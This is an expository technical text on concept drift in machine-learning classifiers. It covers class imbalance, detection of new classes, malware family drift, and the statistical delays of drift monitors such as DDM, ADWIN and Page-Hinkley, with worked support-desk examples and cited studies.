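Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested Google's system on 115,973 past mammograms from breast cancer screening in England. Overall, it correctly cleared 94.3% of the women without cancer, close to the 95.2% for the first human reader. But 4,692 of the images came from a newer scanner model, and the system flagged 10.9% of those for further tests, compared with 6.3% of the images from the same maker's older model. That is about 216 additional women, which raises the overall share of women flagged by only 0.2 percentage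 points.

In late 2023 the researchers ran the system at two London screening services without letting it influence the women's care. It flagged 11.3% of women at one and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. A common summary measure, the probability that a randomly chosen image with cancer scores higher than one without, was still 0.98, as on the older data. The system still ranked the images well, but the cut-off score, which the researchers had set with images from around 2016, was now too low. After about two weeks they raised it, and the shares flagged fell to 6.7% and 10%.

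Kelly and colleagues name the newer scanners as one source of the shift. They also mention that the human readers had become more selective and that the mix of cases had changed, so the scanners probably explain only part of it. A new scanner causes virtual drift because it changes how the same breast looks in an image without changing whether there is a tumour in it.

### Imbalance and overlap between classes

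The arithmetic for the 1% class assumed that the sorter handled it as well as any other class before the drift. Often it does not, because a classifier that minimises its total number of errors tends to favour common classes wherever classes overlap. Suppose safety complaints are 1% of all messages, and a certain wording is ten times as typical of them as of other messages. The probability that a message with this wording is a safety complaint is

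0.01 × 10 / (0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × 1) ≈ 9%

so sending it elsewhere is the better bet. If safety complaints made up half of the messages, the probability would be 91%. The best boundary therefore depends on how common each class is, and when classes are very unequal it runs deep inside the territory of the rare one.

Brzezinski and colleagues studied how class imbalance interacts with drift. They generated 385 two-class streams of 200,000 examples, in which any drift ran from example 70,000 to example 100,000, and tested five online classifiers. Their main score was the G-mean, the square root of the product of the two classes' recalls, which is zero if the classifier misses either class completely. Imbalance by itself had almost no effect when the rare class made up 10% to 40% of the examples. At 1% or 2%, an ordinary Hoeffding tree and an ordinary ensemble of such trees had G-means of about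 0.1, and the ensemble's recall on the rare class was as low as 2%. Ensembles that train more often on rare examples or less often on common ones did much better.

In one set of streams with a local drift, the region of one class split into five clusters. When both classes were equally common, the score of the ensemble that trains more often on rare examples fell from 0.989 to 0.919. When the splitting class made up 1% of the stream throughout, the same ensemble scored 0.271 after the drift. If it still got nearly all of the common class right, it recognised only about 7% of the rare class, and its overall accuracy dropped by less than one point.

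Earlier training on a class seems to matter a great deal. The score of the ensemble that trains less often on common examples dropped to 0.519 when one class had been rare from the start. It dropped only to 0.892 when the classes were equal at first and that class shrank to 1% during the same drift, probably because the ensemble had trained on many more examples of the class before the change.

Brzezinski and colleagues also varied where the rare class's examples lie. Borderline examples are in the region where the classes overlap. Isolated examples, which the paper calls rare, form groups of one to three deep inside the other class's region. In balanced streams, making every example of one class borderline reduced the best ensemble's G-mean only from 0.982 to 0.963, but making 20% of them isolated reduced it to 0.885. Classifiers did not recover when isolated examples appeared through a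 drift. Overlap did more harm in combination with other difficulties. For example, the ordinary classifiers scored zero when a class made up 1% of the stream, was split into five clusters and had 40% borderline examples.

These streams are artificial, but the paper's four real ones, from tweets, reviews, product descriptions and credit scoring, suggest that isolated examples are common in practice. Scores were generally lower on the real streams, even though the smaller class had between 12% and 34% of the examples, which would have been harmless in the artificial streams. In the product stream, at most 1% of the smaller class's examples had mostly neighbours of their own class. The arrangement of a class's examples may therefore matter more than their number, and a count of messages per queue would not show how they are arranged.

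More recent work no longer assumes that one class stays rare. *Inference-Time Prior Adaptation for Imbalanced Data Streams under Concept Drift* (2026) notes that in many real streams the ratio between the largest and smallest class changes over time. *LSH-DynED* (2025) adds that the majority class can become the minority class and vice versa, and that overlap among several classes makes the problem harder.

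The same imbalance can hide a drift in unlabeled data. *Learning Unbiased Cluster Descriptors for Interpretable Imbalanced Concept Drift Detection* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) calls this the masking effect. Its example is a small group of COVID-19 patients, infected with an evolving virus strain, alongside a large group of healthy people. The patients' data may change completely while the distribution of the whole dataset looks almost the same.

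## When a new class appears

Some drifts add a class that was not in the sorter's training data. Suppose the company starts a repair service and customers begin to write about repairs. The sorter has ten queues, none of them for repairs, and it must assign every message to one of the ten. A decision tree sends every message to some leaf, and each leaf predicts a known class. A neural network usually divides a total probability of 1 among the known classes and predicts the one with the largest share. Every message about repairs therefore gets a wrong label until somebody adds the class to the model.

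### How many errors, and in which queues

If the new class takes a fraction r of the stream and the sorter handles all other messages as before, overall accuracy falls from A to

A′ = (1 − r) × A

If ten queues are equally common, recall is 90% in each, and repairs make up 10% of the traffic, accuracy falls to 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. Even a sorter that made no mistakes on the old queues could not exceed 90%.

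Recall in the old queues stays at 90%, so only their precision falls. In an example with 10,000 messages, 1,000 are about repairs and 900 belong to each old queue, and the sorter's ordinary mistakes are spread evenly.

| | Before | All repair messages go to faulty products | Repair messages scatter evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 90% | 81% | 81% |
| Messages sent to faulty products | 1,000 | 1,900 | 1,000 |
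| Precision in faulty products | 90% | 43% | 81% |
| Precision in each other queue | 90% | 90% | 81% |

In the middle column, the faulty-products team receives 810 messages of its own and 1,090 that belong elsewhere, and it will probably complain within a day. When the repair messages scatter across the teams, each team receives as many messages as before, but 19% of them belong elsewhere, up from 10%. Scattering is more likely when the new class does not resemble any particular old class.

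Failure on a rare class barely changes overall accuracy. If repairs made up only 1% of the traffic, accuracy would fall from 90% to 89.1%.

### Prompt labels and missing labels

When labels arrive promptly, a new class is the easiest kind of drift to notice. The error rate rises by r × A, or 9 percentage points in the example, but detecting the change doesn't require a statistical test. The first message with the label "repairs" reveals the new class, because that label is not on the sorter's list.

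This works only if the staff have created the new queue. Until they do, agents will probably file repair messages under faulty products. If the sorter does the same, its predictions match the labels and its error record looks normal. The new kind of message then counts as an additional cluster in an old class.

Labels often arrive late. For example, a bank learns that a card payment was fraudulent only when the customer reports it. Oliveira, Paiva and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Multi-label Data Stream Classification*, call this delay the least studied of the main problems in their field.

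Komorniczak (2026), in *Open World Autoencoding Drift Detection with Novel Class Recognition*, tested whether a classifier is unsure about examples of a class it has never seen. The test used 150 artificial streams, each with 40,000 examples and 50 numeric features. Each stream started with two known classes, and five, seven or nine more appeared later. The tested programs received labels for only the first 200 examples. One was an ordinary neural network that flagged an example as unknown whenever its highest class probability was below 90%.

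In the streams with five new classes, this network caught 47% of the new examples when the classes overlapped heavily, and only 58% even when they lay far apart. For the other 42% in the far-apart case, it gave a probability of at least 90% to a wrong class. This is probably because a classifier learns the boundary between its known classes, so an example far from that boundary gets a high probability even if the training data contained nothing like it.

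### Detecting a new class before its labels arrive

A better approach is to record where the known classes lie, and not only the boundary between them. Masud, Gao and colleagues (2009), in *Classification and Novel Class Detection in Concept-Drifting Data Streams under Time Constraints*, built a widely used method of this kind, ECSMiner. It assumes that examples of one class lie close together and apart from other classes. It also works under two deadlines, one for the arrival of the true label and an earlier one for the program's own decision. (If the program could wait until the label arrived, nobody would need the program.) It proceeds as follows:

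1. The program trains a classifier on each block of 2,000 labelled examples and keeps the six best classifiers. For each one, it groups the training examples into about 50 clusters, stores the centre and radius of every cluster and deletes the examples. The resulting spheres make up that classifier's known region.
2. When a new example arrives, the program checks whether it falls inside any of the six known regions. If so, the classifiers vote on its class at once. If it falls outside all six, the program puts it in a buffer.
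3. Once the buffer holds more than 50 outliers, the program checks whether they belong together. For each outlier, it computes the average distance a to the 50 nearest outliers and the average distance b to the 50 nearest examples of the closest known class. The score is (b − a) / max(a, b), which lies between −1 and 1.
4. A positive score means that the outlier is closer to other outliers than to any known class. If more than 50 outliers have positive scores as measured against each of the six classifiers, the program declares a new class.
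5. When the true labels arrive, the program trains its next classifier on them. Older classifiers that have never seen the class lose their vote on examples that a newer classifier assigns to it, provided that the examples lie outside the older classifiers' known regions.

If a repair message lies 2 units from its neighbours in the buffer and 8 units from the nearest messages about faulty products, its score is (8 − 2) / 8 = 0.75. To save time, the program scores clusters of outliers instead of individual outliers.

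The numbers in these steps determine how quickly the method can react. If repairs make up 10% of the traffic and every repair message falls outside the known regions, the buffer needs about 510 messages to collect 51 of them. Masud and colleagues mostly gave the program 400 examples to decide on each message, so the first dozen or so repair messages would already have gone to an old queue. At 1% of the traffic, the program would never declare the class, because it discards outliers older than 2,000 examples and the buffer would hold only about 20 repair messages at any time.

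Masud and colleagues measure two kinds of error. Mnew is the percentage of new-class examples that the program assigns to an old class, and Fnew is the percentage of old-class examples that it wrongly flags as new. Because the two percentages have different bases, most flags can be wrong even when Fnew is low, if the new class is rare. Suppose a program has an Mnew of 5% and an Fnew of 3%, and the new class is messages about repairs. If 1,000 of 10,000 messages are about repairs, the program correctly flags 950 and wrongly flags 270, so 22% of its flags are wrong. If only 100 are about repairs, it correctly flags 95 and wrongly flags 297, so 76% of its flags are wrong.

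ECSMiner did well on both measures in its first tests, which included two real datasets. One had 581,000 patches of seven types of forest, ordered so that new types appeared over time. The other had 490,000 network connections, each either normal or one of 22 types of attack. With decision trees as its classifiers, ECSMiner missed 0.2% of the examples from new classes in the forest data and 1.0% in the attack data, and it wrongly flagged 3.0% and 0.9% of the examples from known classes as new. With nearest-neighbour classifiers, it missed 8.4% and 5.9% of the examples from new classes.

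The older detector OLINDDA missed 30.7% and 13.2% when the researchers ran one copy per class. A single copy that merged each new class into its model of normal data missed 70.1% and 96.9%, because the model became so broad that it included later new classes.

### Overlap with an old class

The method fails when a new class partly overlaps an old one. A repair message inside a known region never reaches the buffer, however many similar messages follow. Komorniczak's experiments show how much this matters, because she varied the distance between classes. She also tested two other detectors. MINAS compares the distance between clusters of unknown and known examples with a threshold. Her own method, OWADD, uses an autoencoder, which is a neural network that compresses each example and then tries to reconstruct it. A network trained on known classes usually reconstructs unfamiliar examples badly,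 so OWADD flags examples with a reconstruction error that would be unusual for known ones.

The table gives the results for five new classes. In each cell, the first number is the percentage of new examples missed and the second is the percentage of known examples wrongly flagged.

| Detector | Heavy overlap | Moderate separation | Wide separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECSMiner | 53 / 27 | 7 / 34 | 0.4 / 31 |
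| MINAS | 94 / 3 | 67 / 3 | 20 / 3 |
| OWADD | 58 / 19 | 27 / 18 | 8 / 16 |
| Neural network with 90% threshold | 53 / 31 | 43 / 10 | 42 / 3 |

Under heavy overlap, every detector missed at least half of the examples from the new class. When the classes were far apart, ECSMiner found nearly all of them, but it also flagged about a third of the examples from known classes, ten times the worst rate in its original tests. The difference in labelling probably explains much of this increase. In the original tests, labels kept arriving after a delay, and new classifiers kept updating the known regions. In Komorniczak's tests, ECSMiner had to describe two classes in 50 dimensions from 200 examples and never received another label.

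OWADD evaluates each example separately, so it doesn't need a cluster to form first. It also stores one number per example instead of all 50 features. But it can't check whether the flagged examples have anything in common, and it treats a single strange message from an old class the same as the first message from a new one.

### Too few examples

Requiring a cluster protects against such strays, but it can also cause small classes to be missed. As Masud and colleagues raised the minimum number of similar outliers, ECSMiner at first made fewer false flags, then began to miss new classes that had fewer examples than the minimum in a block of data. Any value between 20 and 100 worked well on their data, and they used 50.

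How many similar cases to wait for before declaring a new class depends on how much harm missing the class could do. A company could wait for 50 similar questions about gift cards, but a hospital would not want to wait for 50 patients with an unknown infection.

### A new class or an old one that has moved

Suppose the buffer fills with short, informal messages unlike anything in the training data. They might be questions about repairs, for which the company needs a new queue, or refund requests from a new chat window, which the sorter should learn to send to an existing queue. If the messages have the same features and arrive at the same rate in both cases, the unlabelled stream is identical. No method that sees only the inputs can tell a new class from an old class whose messages have changed.

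Traffic volumes can give a hint. If refund emails become less common as the strange messages increase, a move is more plausible. But customers may also stop asking for refunds because the company now offers repairs.

ECSMiner was designed to tolerate drift in old classes, and on one artificial stream with drift and no new classes it flagged none of the 250,000 examples as new. This test is easier than it looks, because only the boundary between the two classes moved and every example still fell within the range of earlier inputs. A second artificial stream is better evidence, because its classes shifted steadily through the input space. There, ECSMiner with decision trees wrongly flagged only 0.02% of the old examples. The shift was slow, though, and each new batch of labels let the program extend its known regions. When a web form replaces every refund email overnight, the whole class lands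 outside all six regions at once, and ECSMiner would probably keep declaring it new until labels arrived.

Classes that come back cause a similar problem. ECSMiner treats a class as new if none of its current classifiers has trained on it. If gift-wrapping questions stop in January and return in December, after the program has replaced all the classifiers trained on them, it will label the class as new again. This is accurate enough for sorting, since the program has to relearn the class anyway, but a manager who took the alarm to mean there was a new product would be mistaken.

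### New classes combined with drift, imbalance and missing labels

*Resilient Class-Incremental Learning* (Li, Malialis and Polycarpou, 2026) compared ten methods on nine streams that combined several of these difficulties. The streams ranged from about 5,000 to 56,000 examples. Each had one common class and several rare ones, and began with one or two known classes and ended with three to ten. The reported imbalance rate was below 5% in eight streams, and eight had known drifts. No method received labels after an initial training set.

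Their own method, SCIL, combines a classifier with an autoencoder. It first predicts a class for each example. If the autoencoder's reconstruction error is larger than for any stored example of that class, SCIL treats the example as new and stores it separately. Once it has 30 such examples, it declares a new class and trains a new model on stored examples of every class, adding artificial examples of the rare ones. It also updates its model every 2,000 examples, using its earlier predictions in place of the missing labels.

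Training a classifier on its own predictions can amplify its mistakes. In a stream of handwritten digits, some zeros were stored as twos, and the artificial examples made from them formed a ring of supposed twos around the zeros. SCIL therefore discards stored examples far from the centre of their class before it trains a new model. It does this only when a new class appears, because frequent filtering would also remove examples that had genuinely drifted.

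The table compares SCIL with a baseline that lacks the regular updates and with OCGCD, a method that adds and merges clusters as the stream goes on. For n classes, the G-mean is the nth root of the product of their recalls.

| Stream | Baseline: accuracy / G-mean | OCGCD: accuracy / G-mean | SCIL: accuracy / G-mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial clusters, 2 classes growing to 7 | 0.987 / 0.273 | 0.993 / 0.876 | 0.993 / 0.992 |
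| Handwritten digits, 2 growing to 10 | 0.969 / 0.209 | 0.962 / 0.538 | 0.970 / 0.920 |
| Forest types, 2 growing to 4 | 0.994 / 0.658 | 0.994 / 0.471 | 0.998 / 0.914 |

The three methods have almost the same accuracy because new classes make up only a small part of each stream. The G-means show that the baseline recognised some classes very poorly for much of the time.

The drifts in these streams were mild. In the artificial clusters, the common class moved by half a standard deviation along each feature, and the other classes lay many standard deviations away. In the network-attack stream, the researchers multiplied the feature values by 0.9. Even so, on two streams the G-means of some rival methods fell to zero after a drift, because those methods assigned drifted examples of the common class to rare classes. SCIL avoided this, but the experiment does not show how it would perform if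 an old class jumped to a distant region or a new class heavily overlapped an old one. Its lowest G-mean, 0.824, came on data from space shuttle sensors, the one stream in which the researchers did not know whether or how the data drifted.

### Malware families

These problems occur together in malicious software. Analysts group malicious programs into families that share code or behaviour, and new families appear all the time. *MADAR* (2025) counted 913 families in its January data. Only 551 of them occurred again in February, along with 425 others.

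A new malware family is a new class if the classifier names families. If the classifier only separates malicious apps from harmless ones, the family is a new cluster within the malicious class, and the classifier may still detect some of its apps.

Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *McNdroid*, measured the second kind of program over a long period. They collected 858,859 Android apps from 2013 to 2025, excluding 2015, with malicious apps from 1,354 families. They trained six types of model on features such as the permissions an app requests. When training and test apps came from the same period, the models' average F1, which combines precision and recall on malicious apps, was between 89% and 92%. The averages fell to between 39% and 44% when the test apps came from later years, and to between 28% and 36% when the gap was longer. Results varied widely between tests.

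The models kept more of their ability to rank apps by risk. For one of the tree-based models, the chance that a randomly chosen malicious app scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one fell from 98% to 84% at the longest gap. Part of the loss may therefore come from a cut-off that no longer fits, as with the newer mammography scanners.

These figures do not separate new families from changes in existing ones, or from changes in harmless apps. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) identifies changes within existing families as the main source of drift, for example when malware developers add functions or disguise their code. *FARM* (2026), which works on Windows malware, treats behaviour changes in known families and the appearance of new families as different problems and tests them separately.

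The choice of features can also create overlap. Kamol and colleagues built their list of permissions, code calls and similar features from 2013 apps only, to keep later information out of the training data, and then dropped the uninformative ones. This was sensible, and a company deploying a model in 2013 would have faced the same limit. But if a later family differs from harmless apps only in something that no 2013 app did, the features don't capture the difference, and no rule based on distance can detect it.

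Many families are also too small for a detector that needs a cluster of examples. *AndroTruth* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) collects 8,172 malicious Android apps from 187 families that security experts had named in published reports. Of these families, 91 have fewer than ten apps in the collection, whereas ECSMiner would need a cluster of 51 and SCIL one of 30. The larger collection *LAMDA* (2025) contains about 150,000 singletons, which are malicious apps that could not be reliably assigned to a family.

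Labels do not always show whether a family is new. Most researchers take family names from tools that combine the verdicts of many antivirus programs. Bai and colleagues compared two such tools with names assigned by experts. Both tools gave a family name to 7,243 apps, and for 25% of these they gave the same wrong name. One tool labelled 145 apps from Godfather, a family that steals banking details, as Cerberus, the older family from which Godfather descends. A classifier trained on those labels would treat Godfather as a changed form of Cerberus instead of a new family.

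Names from experts are more reliable but slow to appear. Bai and colleagues measured the time between an app's first upload to the scanning service VirusTotal and its appearance in a public expert report. The delay was at most 30 days for 11% of the apps and more than a year for 28%. Security firms may know a family before they publish a report on it, so these figures overstate the delay for a firm with its own analysts.

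Once labels arrive, a neural network trained only on the new families tends to lose its ability to recognise the old ones, which is called catastrophic forgetting. *MalCL* (2025) cites an earlier finding that remedies borrowed from image recognition did no better on known malware than training on the new data alone. Its own method trains a second network to generate artificial examples of the old families and mixes these with the new data.

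## When a monitor of the overall error rate detects a drift

When a company promptly learns the correct queue for each message, it can feed the sorter's record of right and wrong answers to a drift detector. The detector can detect a drift only through the jump in the overall error rate, Δe = s × d, where s is the share of messages affected and d is the rise in their error rate. A severe local failure can therefore look like chance variation when s is small. The delay before an alarm depends on how many messages the detector needs to distinguish such a failure from chance.

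### How the wait grows as the affected share shrinks

Let p be the sorter's error rate before the drift. In n messages it makes np mistakes on average, with a standard deviation of √(np(1 − p)). After the drift, n messages contain nΔe additional mistakes. Suppose a simple test raises an alarm when the count of mistakes exceeds its old average by three standard deviations. The additional mistakes reach that margin when

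nΔe = 3√(np(1 − p)), which gives n = 9p(1 − p) / Δe²

For a sorter with an error rate of 10%, n = 0.81 / Δe². The extra mistakes grow in proportion to n, but the chance variation grows only in proportion to √n, so a long enough count detects any lasting rise in the error rate. If the rise is one tenth as large, the count has to be a hundred times as long.

The table applies the formula to ten equally common classes. The error rate among the affected messages rises from 10% to 30%, so d is 20 percentage points. This drift is milder than in the earlier examples, where that error rate rose to 70%.

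| What changes | Affected share s | Overall rise Δe | Messages needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten classes | 100% | 20 points | 20 |
| Five classes | 50% | 10 points | 81 |
| One class | 10% | 2 points | 2,025 |
| Half of one class | 5% | 1 point | 8,100 |
| A tenth of one class | 1% | 0.2 points | 202,500 |

At 1,000 messages a day, the company would notice a drift in all classes within about half an hour, a drift in one class after two days, and a drift in a tenth of one class after more than six months.

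Without drift, 2,025 messages would contain about 203 mistakes, with a standard deviation of 13.5. Drift in one class adds about 40 mistakes, all among the roughly 200 messages of that class, where the number of mistakes triples from about 20 to about 61. Counting that class separately would reveal the drift much sooner, because the other nine classes contribute most of the chance variation in the overall count and none of the rise.

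The figures in the table are somewhat optimistic. At these figures, the chance of an alarm is only about 50%, and raising it to 98% for one drifting class takes about 6,000 messages. They also apply only if the old error rate is known exactly and the test starts counting when the drift begins.

A drift is also easier to miss in a classifier that already made many errors. If the sorter had been wrong on 1% of messages, the test would detect a rise of two percentage points after 223 messages, but if it had been wrong on 30%, the test would need 4,725.

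The three-standard-deviation margin comes from DDM (drift detection method), a widely used detector. As Dalle Lucca Tosi and Theobald (2023) explain in *OPTWIN*, DDM tracks the error rate p and its standard deviation σ, stores the lowest values so far, and raises an alarm when

p + σ ≥ p_min + 3σ_min

DDM averages the error rate over all results since its last alarm, so the old results further dilute the rise. If 10,000 messages at an error rate of 10% came before the drift, the alarm level is about 10.9%, and after a drift in one class the average takes about 4,800 messages to reach it. Khan and Sadaoui describe a variant, RDDM, that keeps the same margin but discards outdated results.

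### ADWIN's threshold

ADWIN raises an alarm when the average of the older results in its window and the average of the newer ones differ by more than

ε = √( ln(4|W| / δ) / (2m) ), where 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁

Here |W| is the number of results in the window, n₀ and n₁ are the numbers in the older and newer parts, and δ is a setting that limits the risk of a false alarm. If the older part is very long, m is almost equal to n₁. Solving for the number of new results that makes ε as small as the rise gives

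n₁ ≈ ln(4|W| / δ) / (2Δe²)

With a million results in the window and δ = 0.002, a common default, n₁ is about 10.7 / Δe², so it again depends on the square of Δe. n₁ is roughly 270 messages if all ten classes drift, 27,000 if one does and 107,000 if half of one does.

These numbers are about thirteen times those of the simple test because ADWIN's guarantee is much broader. The drift could have begun at any point, so ADWIN has to check many ways of splitting the window, and the logarithm in its formula corrects for those repeated checks. The formula also holds for any results between 0 and 1, however much they vary, whereas the simple test uses the fact that the results of a sorter with a 10% error rate vary relatively little. Bifet and Gavaldà also give a tighter formula that uses the observed variance. With that formula, a drift in one class takes about 11,000 messages to detect.

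The older part of the window must also be long enough, because m is always smaller than n₀. If it holds few results, the monitor can't confirm a small rise however many new results arrive. For example, the basic formula needs an m of nearly 100,000 to confirm a one-point rise, so an older part of 10,000 results is too short. A monitor that has just reset itself after an alarm is therefore worse at detecting small drifts for some time.

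### The Page-Hinkley delay

After a lasting rise of Δe, each message adds Δe minus the tolerance to the Page-Hinkley test's running total on average, so the total reaches the threshold λ after about

λ / (Δe − tolerance)

messages. CapyMOA, a Python library for learning from streams, sets λ to 50 and the tolerance to 0.005 by default. With these values the delay is about 256 messages if all ten classes drift, 3,333 if one does and 10,000 if half of one does.

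The 0.5-point tolerance removes a fortieth of a 20-point rise but half of a one-point rise. A rise at or below the tolerance does not accumulate, and any alarm that follows is due to chance. With d at 20 points, this is the case when the affected share is 2.5% or less. A class that makes up 0.5% of the stream could go from always right to always wrong without adding anything to the accumulated total.

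This delay seems to grow in proportion to 1/Δe rather than 1/Δe² because λ stays at 50 in all three cases, a value far too cautious for a 20-point rise. To detect a rise of a given size as fast as possible without more false alarms, a user would set the tolerance to about half that rise and increase λ as the rise gets smaller. The delay then grows in proportion to 1/Δe².

The delay formula also assumes that the test subtracts the old error rate from each result. Common implementations instead subtract the average error rate so far, which starts to rise when the drift begins. If half a class drifts and the overall rate rises by one point, the average has risen by half a point once as many messages have arrived after the drift as before it. From then on the total shrinks. On average, it reaches 50 only if at least about 26,000 messages came before the drift.

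CapyMOA also multiplies the total by a forgetting factor of 0.9999 at every step, so the total levels off at 10,000 times the average gain per message. When half a class drifts, that gain is 0.005 even with a fixed reference. The total then levels off at exactly 50, the alarm threshold, so an alarm depends on a chance run of mistakes. When one whole class drifts, the total would level off at 150, and the forgetting factor lengthens the delay from 3,333 messages to about 4,100.

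### The price of a more sensitive setting

Lowering λ shortens these delays, but false alarms rise steeply. In CUSUM, the family of tests to which Page-Hinkley belongs, the delay grows linearly with the threshold, while the average time between false alarms grows exponentially (*Sequential change-point detection*, 2022).

The table applies this to a sorter with an error rate of 10% and a tolerance of 0.005. The last column uses a standard approximation for a test that subtracts a fixed error rate.

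| Threshold λ | Delay when one class drifts | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3,333 messages | about 450,000 messages |
| 25 | 1,667 messages | about 22,000 messages |
| 8 | 533 messages | about 1,000 messages |

Lowering λ from 50 to 25 halves the delay and makes false alarms about twenty times as frequent. At λ = 8, a real drift would trigger an alarm after about half a day, but the company would also get a false alarm about once a day, and the staff couldn't tell the real alarm from the false ones.

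False alarms waste computing time when each one triggers retraining. Dalle Lucca Tosi and Theobald retrained an image-classifying neural network after every alarm. Running and retraining the network took 21% less time with their own detector, OPTWIN, than with ADWIN, because OPTWIN raised fewer false alarms.

A better detector can't remove this trade-off. Ram and Ramdas (2026), in *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means*, consider every detector that runs for at least γ examples on average before a false alarm. As γ grows, the average delay for the least favourable starting time is at least about

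ln γ / I

where I is the average amount of evidence that one example provides for the new distribution over the closest distribution that would count as no drift. (Statisticians call this quantity a Kullback-Leibler divergence.) For a record of right and wrong answers and a small rise, I is approximately Δe² / (2p(1 − p)), so the best possible delay also grows as 1/Δe². The quadratic cost of dilution therefore comes from the small amount of information in each result. Ram and Ramdas also construct a detector that reaches the bound for any data with a fixed range, without knowing in advance how large the change will be.

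The bound is exact only in the limit of very rare false alarms, so reading a minimum delay for the support desk from it would be misleading. But it does show how much extra caution lengthens the delay. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds about 15 messages to the best possible delay if all ten classes drift, 1,100 if one does and 4,300 if half of one does. A company that worries mainly about global drift can therefore set a very cautious threshold with almost no extra delay, but for a company that worries about single classes, the same caution adds days of misrouted mail.

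Giobergia and colleagues found that four common detectors were nearly perfect when the drift affected about 10% of the loan applicants or more, but none was satisfactory for much smaller groups. Dilution probably explains only part of this failure, since each test stream had 200,000 applicants, enough for a simple test to detect a rise of one or two percentage points in the overall error rate. The rise would have been even smaller where the old and new loan rules partly agreed.

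### When the classifier recovers before the alarm

All the delays so far apply only if the additional errors continue at the same rate until the alarm. But an online classifier learns from each labelled message, so its error rate falls while the monitor is counting. A Page-Hinkley test with λ = 50 needs at least 50 errors above the normal number to raise an alarm. If the classifier makes fewer than that before it has learned the new concept, the test's total peaks below the threshold and falls again without an alarm.

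*The Blind Spot Paradox* (Minato, Popineau and colleagues, 2026) describes drift detection as a race, in which the monitor must count enough errors to detect the drift before the classifier adapts to it. A larger drift produces more errors per example, which helps the monitor, but it also gives the classifier clearer evidence to learn from. If the classifier's learning speeds up more than the monitor's error count does, a large drift can be harder to detect than a moderate one.

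A missed alarm does less harm if the classifier has already recovered. But staff may still need to know that customers' behaviour or a routing rule has changed, perhaps because other programs depend on the same data.

Minato and colleagues derive a condition under which the monitor will probably miss the drift. Suppose that the total is zero when the drift begins, and that the error rate stays Δe above normal for W examples and then returns to its old level. Let g be Δe minus the tolerance. The monitor misses the drift with a probability of at least 1 − q if

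λ ≥ gW + √( (W/2) ln(W/q) )

The monitor accumulates gW on average while the errors last, and the square root is a margin for chance.

If λ = 50, the error rate rises by 33 points, the tolerance is 0.01 and the errors last for 80 examples, then g is 0.32 and the average total is 25.6. For q = 0.05, the margin for chance is about 17.2. Their sum is 42.8, which is less than 50, so the monitor misses the drift with a probability of at least 95%. The condition holds as long as the errors last no more than 96 examples. Beyond that, it no longer guarantees this probability of a miss, but the average total doesn't reach 50 until the errors have lasted for about 156 examples.

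### Experiments with an adaptive forest

Minato and colleagues tested this with an adaptive random forest of ten Hoeffding trees that vote on each prediction. Each tree has its own ADWIN detector to monitor its errors. When the detector signals a possible drift, the forest starts training a replacement tree in the background, and it swaps the trees when the detector confirms the drift. A separate Page-Hinkley-type test, which subtracts a fixed error rate, monitored the whole forest's errors.

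The test data had two numerical features and two classes, and the boundary between the classes jumped at a known moment. Every example between the old and new boundaries changed its class, so d was close to 100 points and Δe was roughly equal to the affected share s. The researchers varied Δe from 2 to 50 points by moving the boundary by different distances, and ran 100 streams for each distance.

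| Threshold λ | Result |
|---|---|
| 50 | The monitor detected fewer than 1% of drifts at every size |
| 25 | It missed every drift below about 11 points, 8% near 33 points and 96% at 50 points |
| 8 | It detected drifts above 15 points reliably, but normal background errors would cause many false alarms |

At λ = 25, the monitor misses small and large drifts for different reasons. Small drifts produce too few errors per example, which is again the dilution problem. Large drifts produce many, but for too short a time. The monitor's highest total averaged about 5 for a rise of 3 points, about 33 for rises between 19 and 25 points, and 19 for a rise of 50 points. All of these averages are below a threshold of 50, and only those for the mid-sized rises are above 25.

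The curve turns down because the forest reacts quickly. For rises of 10 points or more, the typical time until the forest replaced its first tree fell roughly as 1/Δe^1.77. Doubling the rise cut the forest's reaction time to less than a third, whereas it cuts the Page-Hinkley delay only to about half. Having ten trees also helps, because the response begins as soon as one of them detects the drift. At a rise of 33 points, the forest reacted on average at least eight times as fast as a single adaptive tree.

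The tree replacements removed very few of the excess errors. Replaying the same streams with parts of the forest's learning switched off showed that ordinary updates to the leaves of the existing trees removed 98.6% of them, while the first replacement removed 0.7% and later ones 0.6%.

That is much faster than in the earlier example of a leaf with 5,000 old "billing" labels. The forest's trees probably had far fewer old examples in the leaves near the boundary. Each tree also counts every example about six times on average, so it collects enough evidence for a new split sooner.

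The replacements still affected detection, because the monitor's total was often close to the threshold. With λ = 50 and a rise of 33 points, the monitor detected 49 of 100 drifts when the researchers blocked all replacements, 18 when they allowed only the first, and none when they allowed all.

The Page-Hinkley test from River, another Python library for stream learning, had the same problem with λ = 25. It missed no drifts between 9 and 25 points, but it missed more of the larger ones and all of them at 50 points. SEA, a set of artificial streams used in many earlier studies, contains no drift above 21 points, which may be why the problem went unnoticed in those studies.

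### A floor of 12 points

Minato and colleagues also looked for a single threshold that would work for a range of drift sizes. For each size, they simulated many drifts and recorded the monitor's highest total in each run. To detect 95% of the drifts, the threshold has to be below the total that 95% of the runs reached. It also has to be high enough to keep false alarms within a fixed limit.

A threshold of about 22 met both requirements for rises between 20 and 40 points. No threshold met them for rises below 12 points, because the forest recovered before the total could exceed what chance would occasionally produce.

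When only one class drifts and the other messages are unaffected, Δe can't exceed that class's share of the stream. A class that makes up less than 12% of the stream therefore stays below the 12-point floor even if the classifier gets every one of its examples wrong. With ten equally common queues and a normal error rate of 10%, the complete failure of one queue raises the overall error rate by only 9 points. The milder drift from the first table, where d is 20 points, would have to affect six of the ten queues to reach the floor.

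The exact number depends on the set-up, which used ten trees, two classes and a tolerance of 0.01. A forest might also take longer to relearn a rare class than a shifted boundary, because examples of the class arrive slowly. The errors would then last longer and add more to the total, so the floor for a rare class could be lower than 12 points.

The floor does not apply to a classifier that never adapts. A frozen sorter keeps making the additional errors, so even a two-point rise in the error rate eventually triggers the Page-Hinkley test, after about 3,333 messages with the default settings. When Minato and colleagues tried a forest without internal detectors, the monitor detected every drift of 25 points or more. But after a 50-point drift, this forest classified about 75% of examples correctly, compared with about 98% for the adaptive forest.

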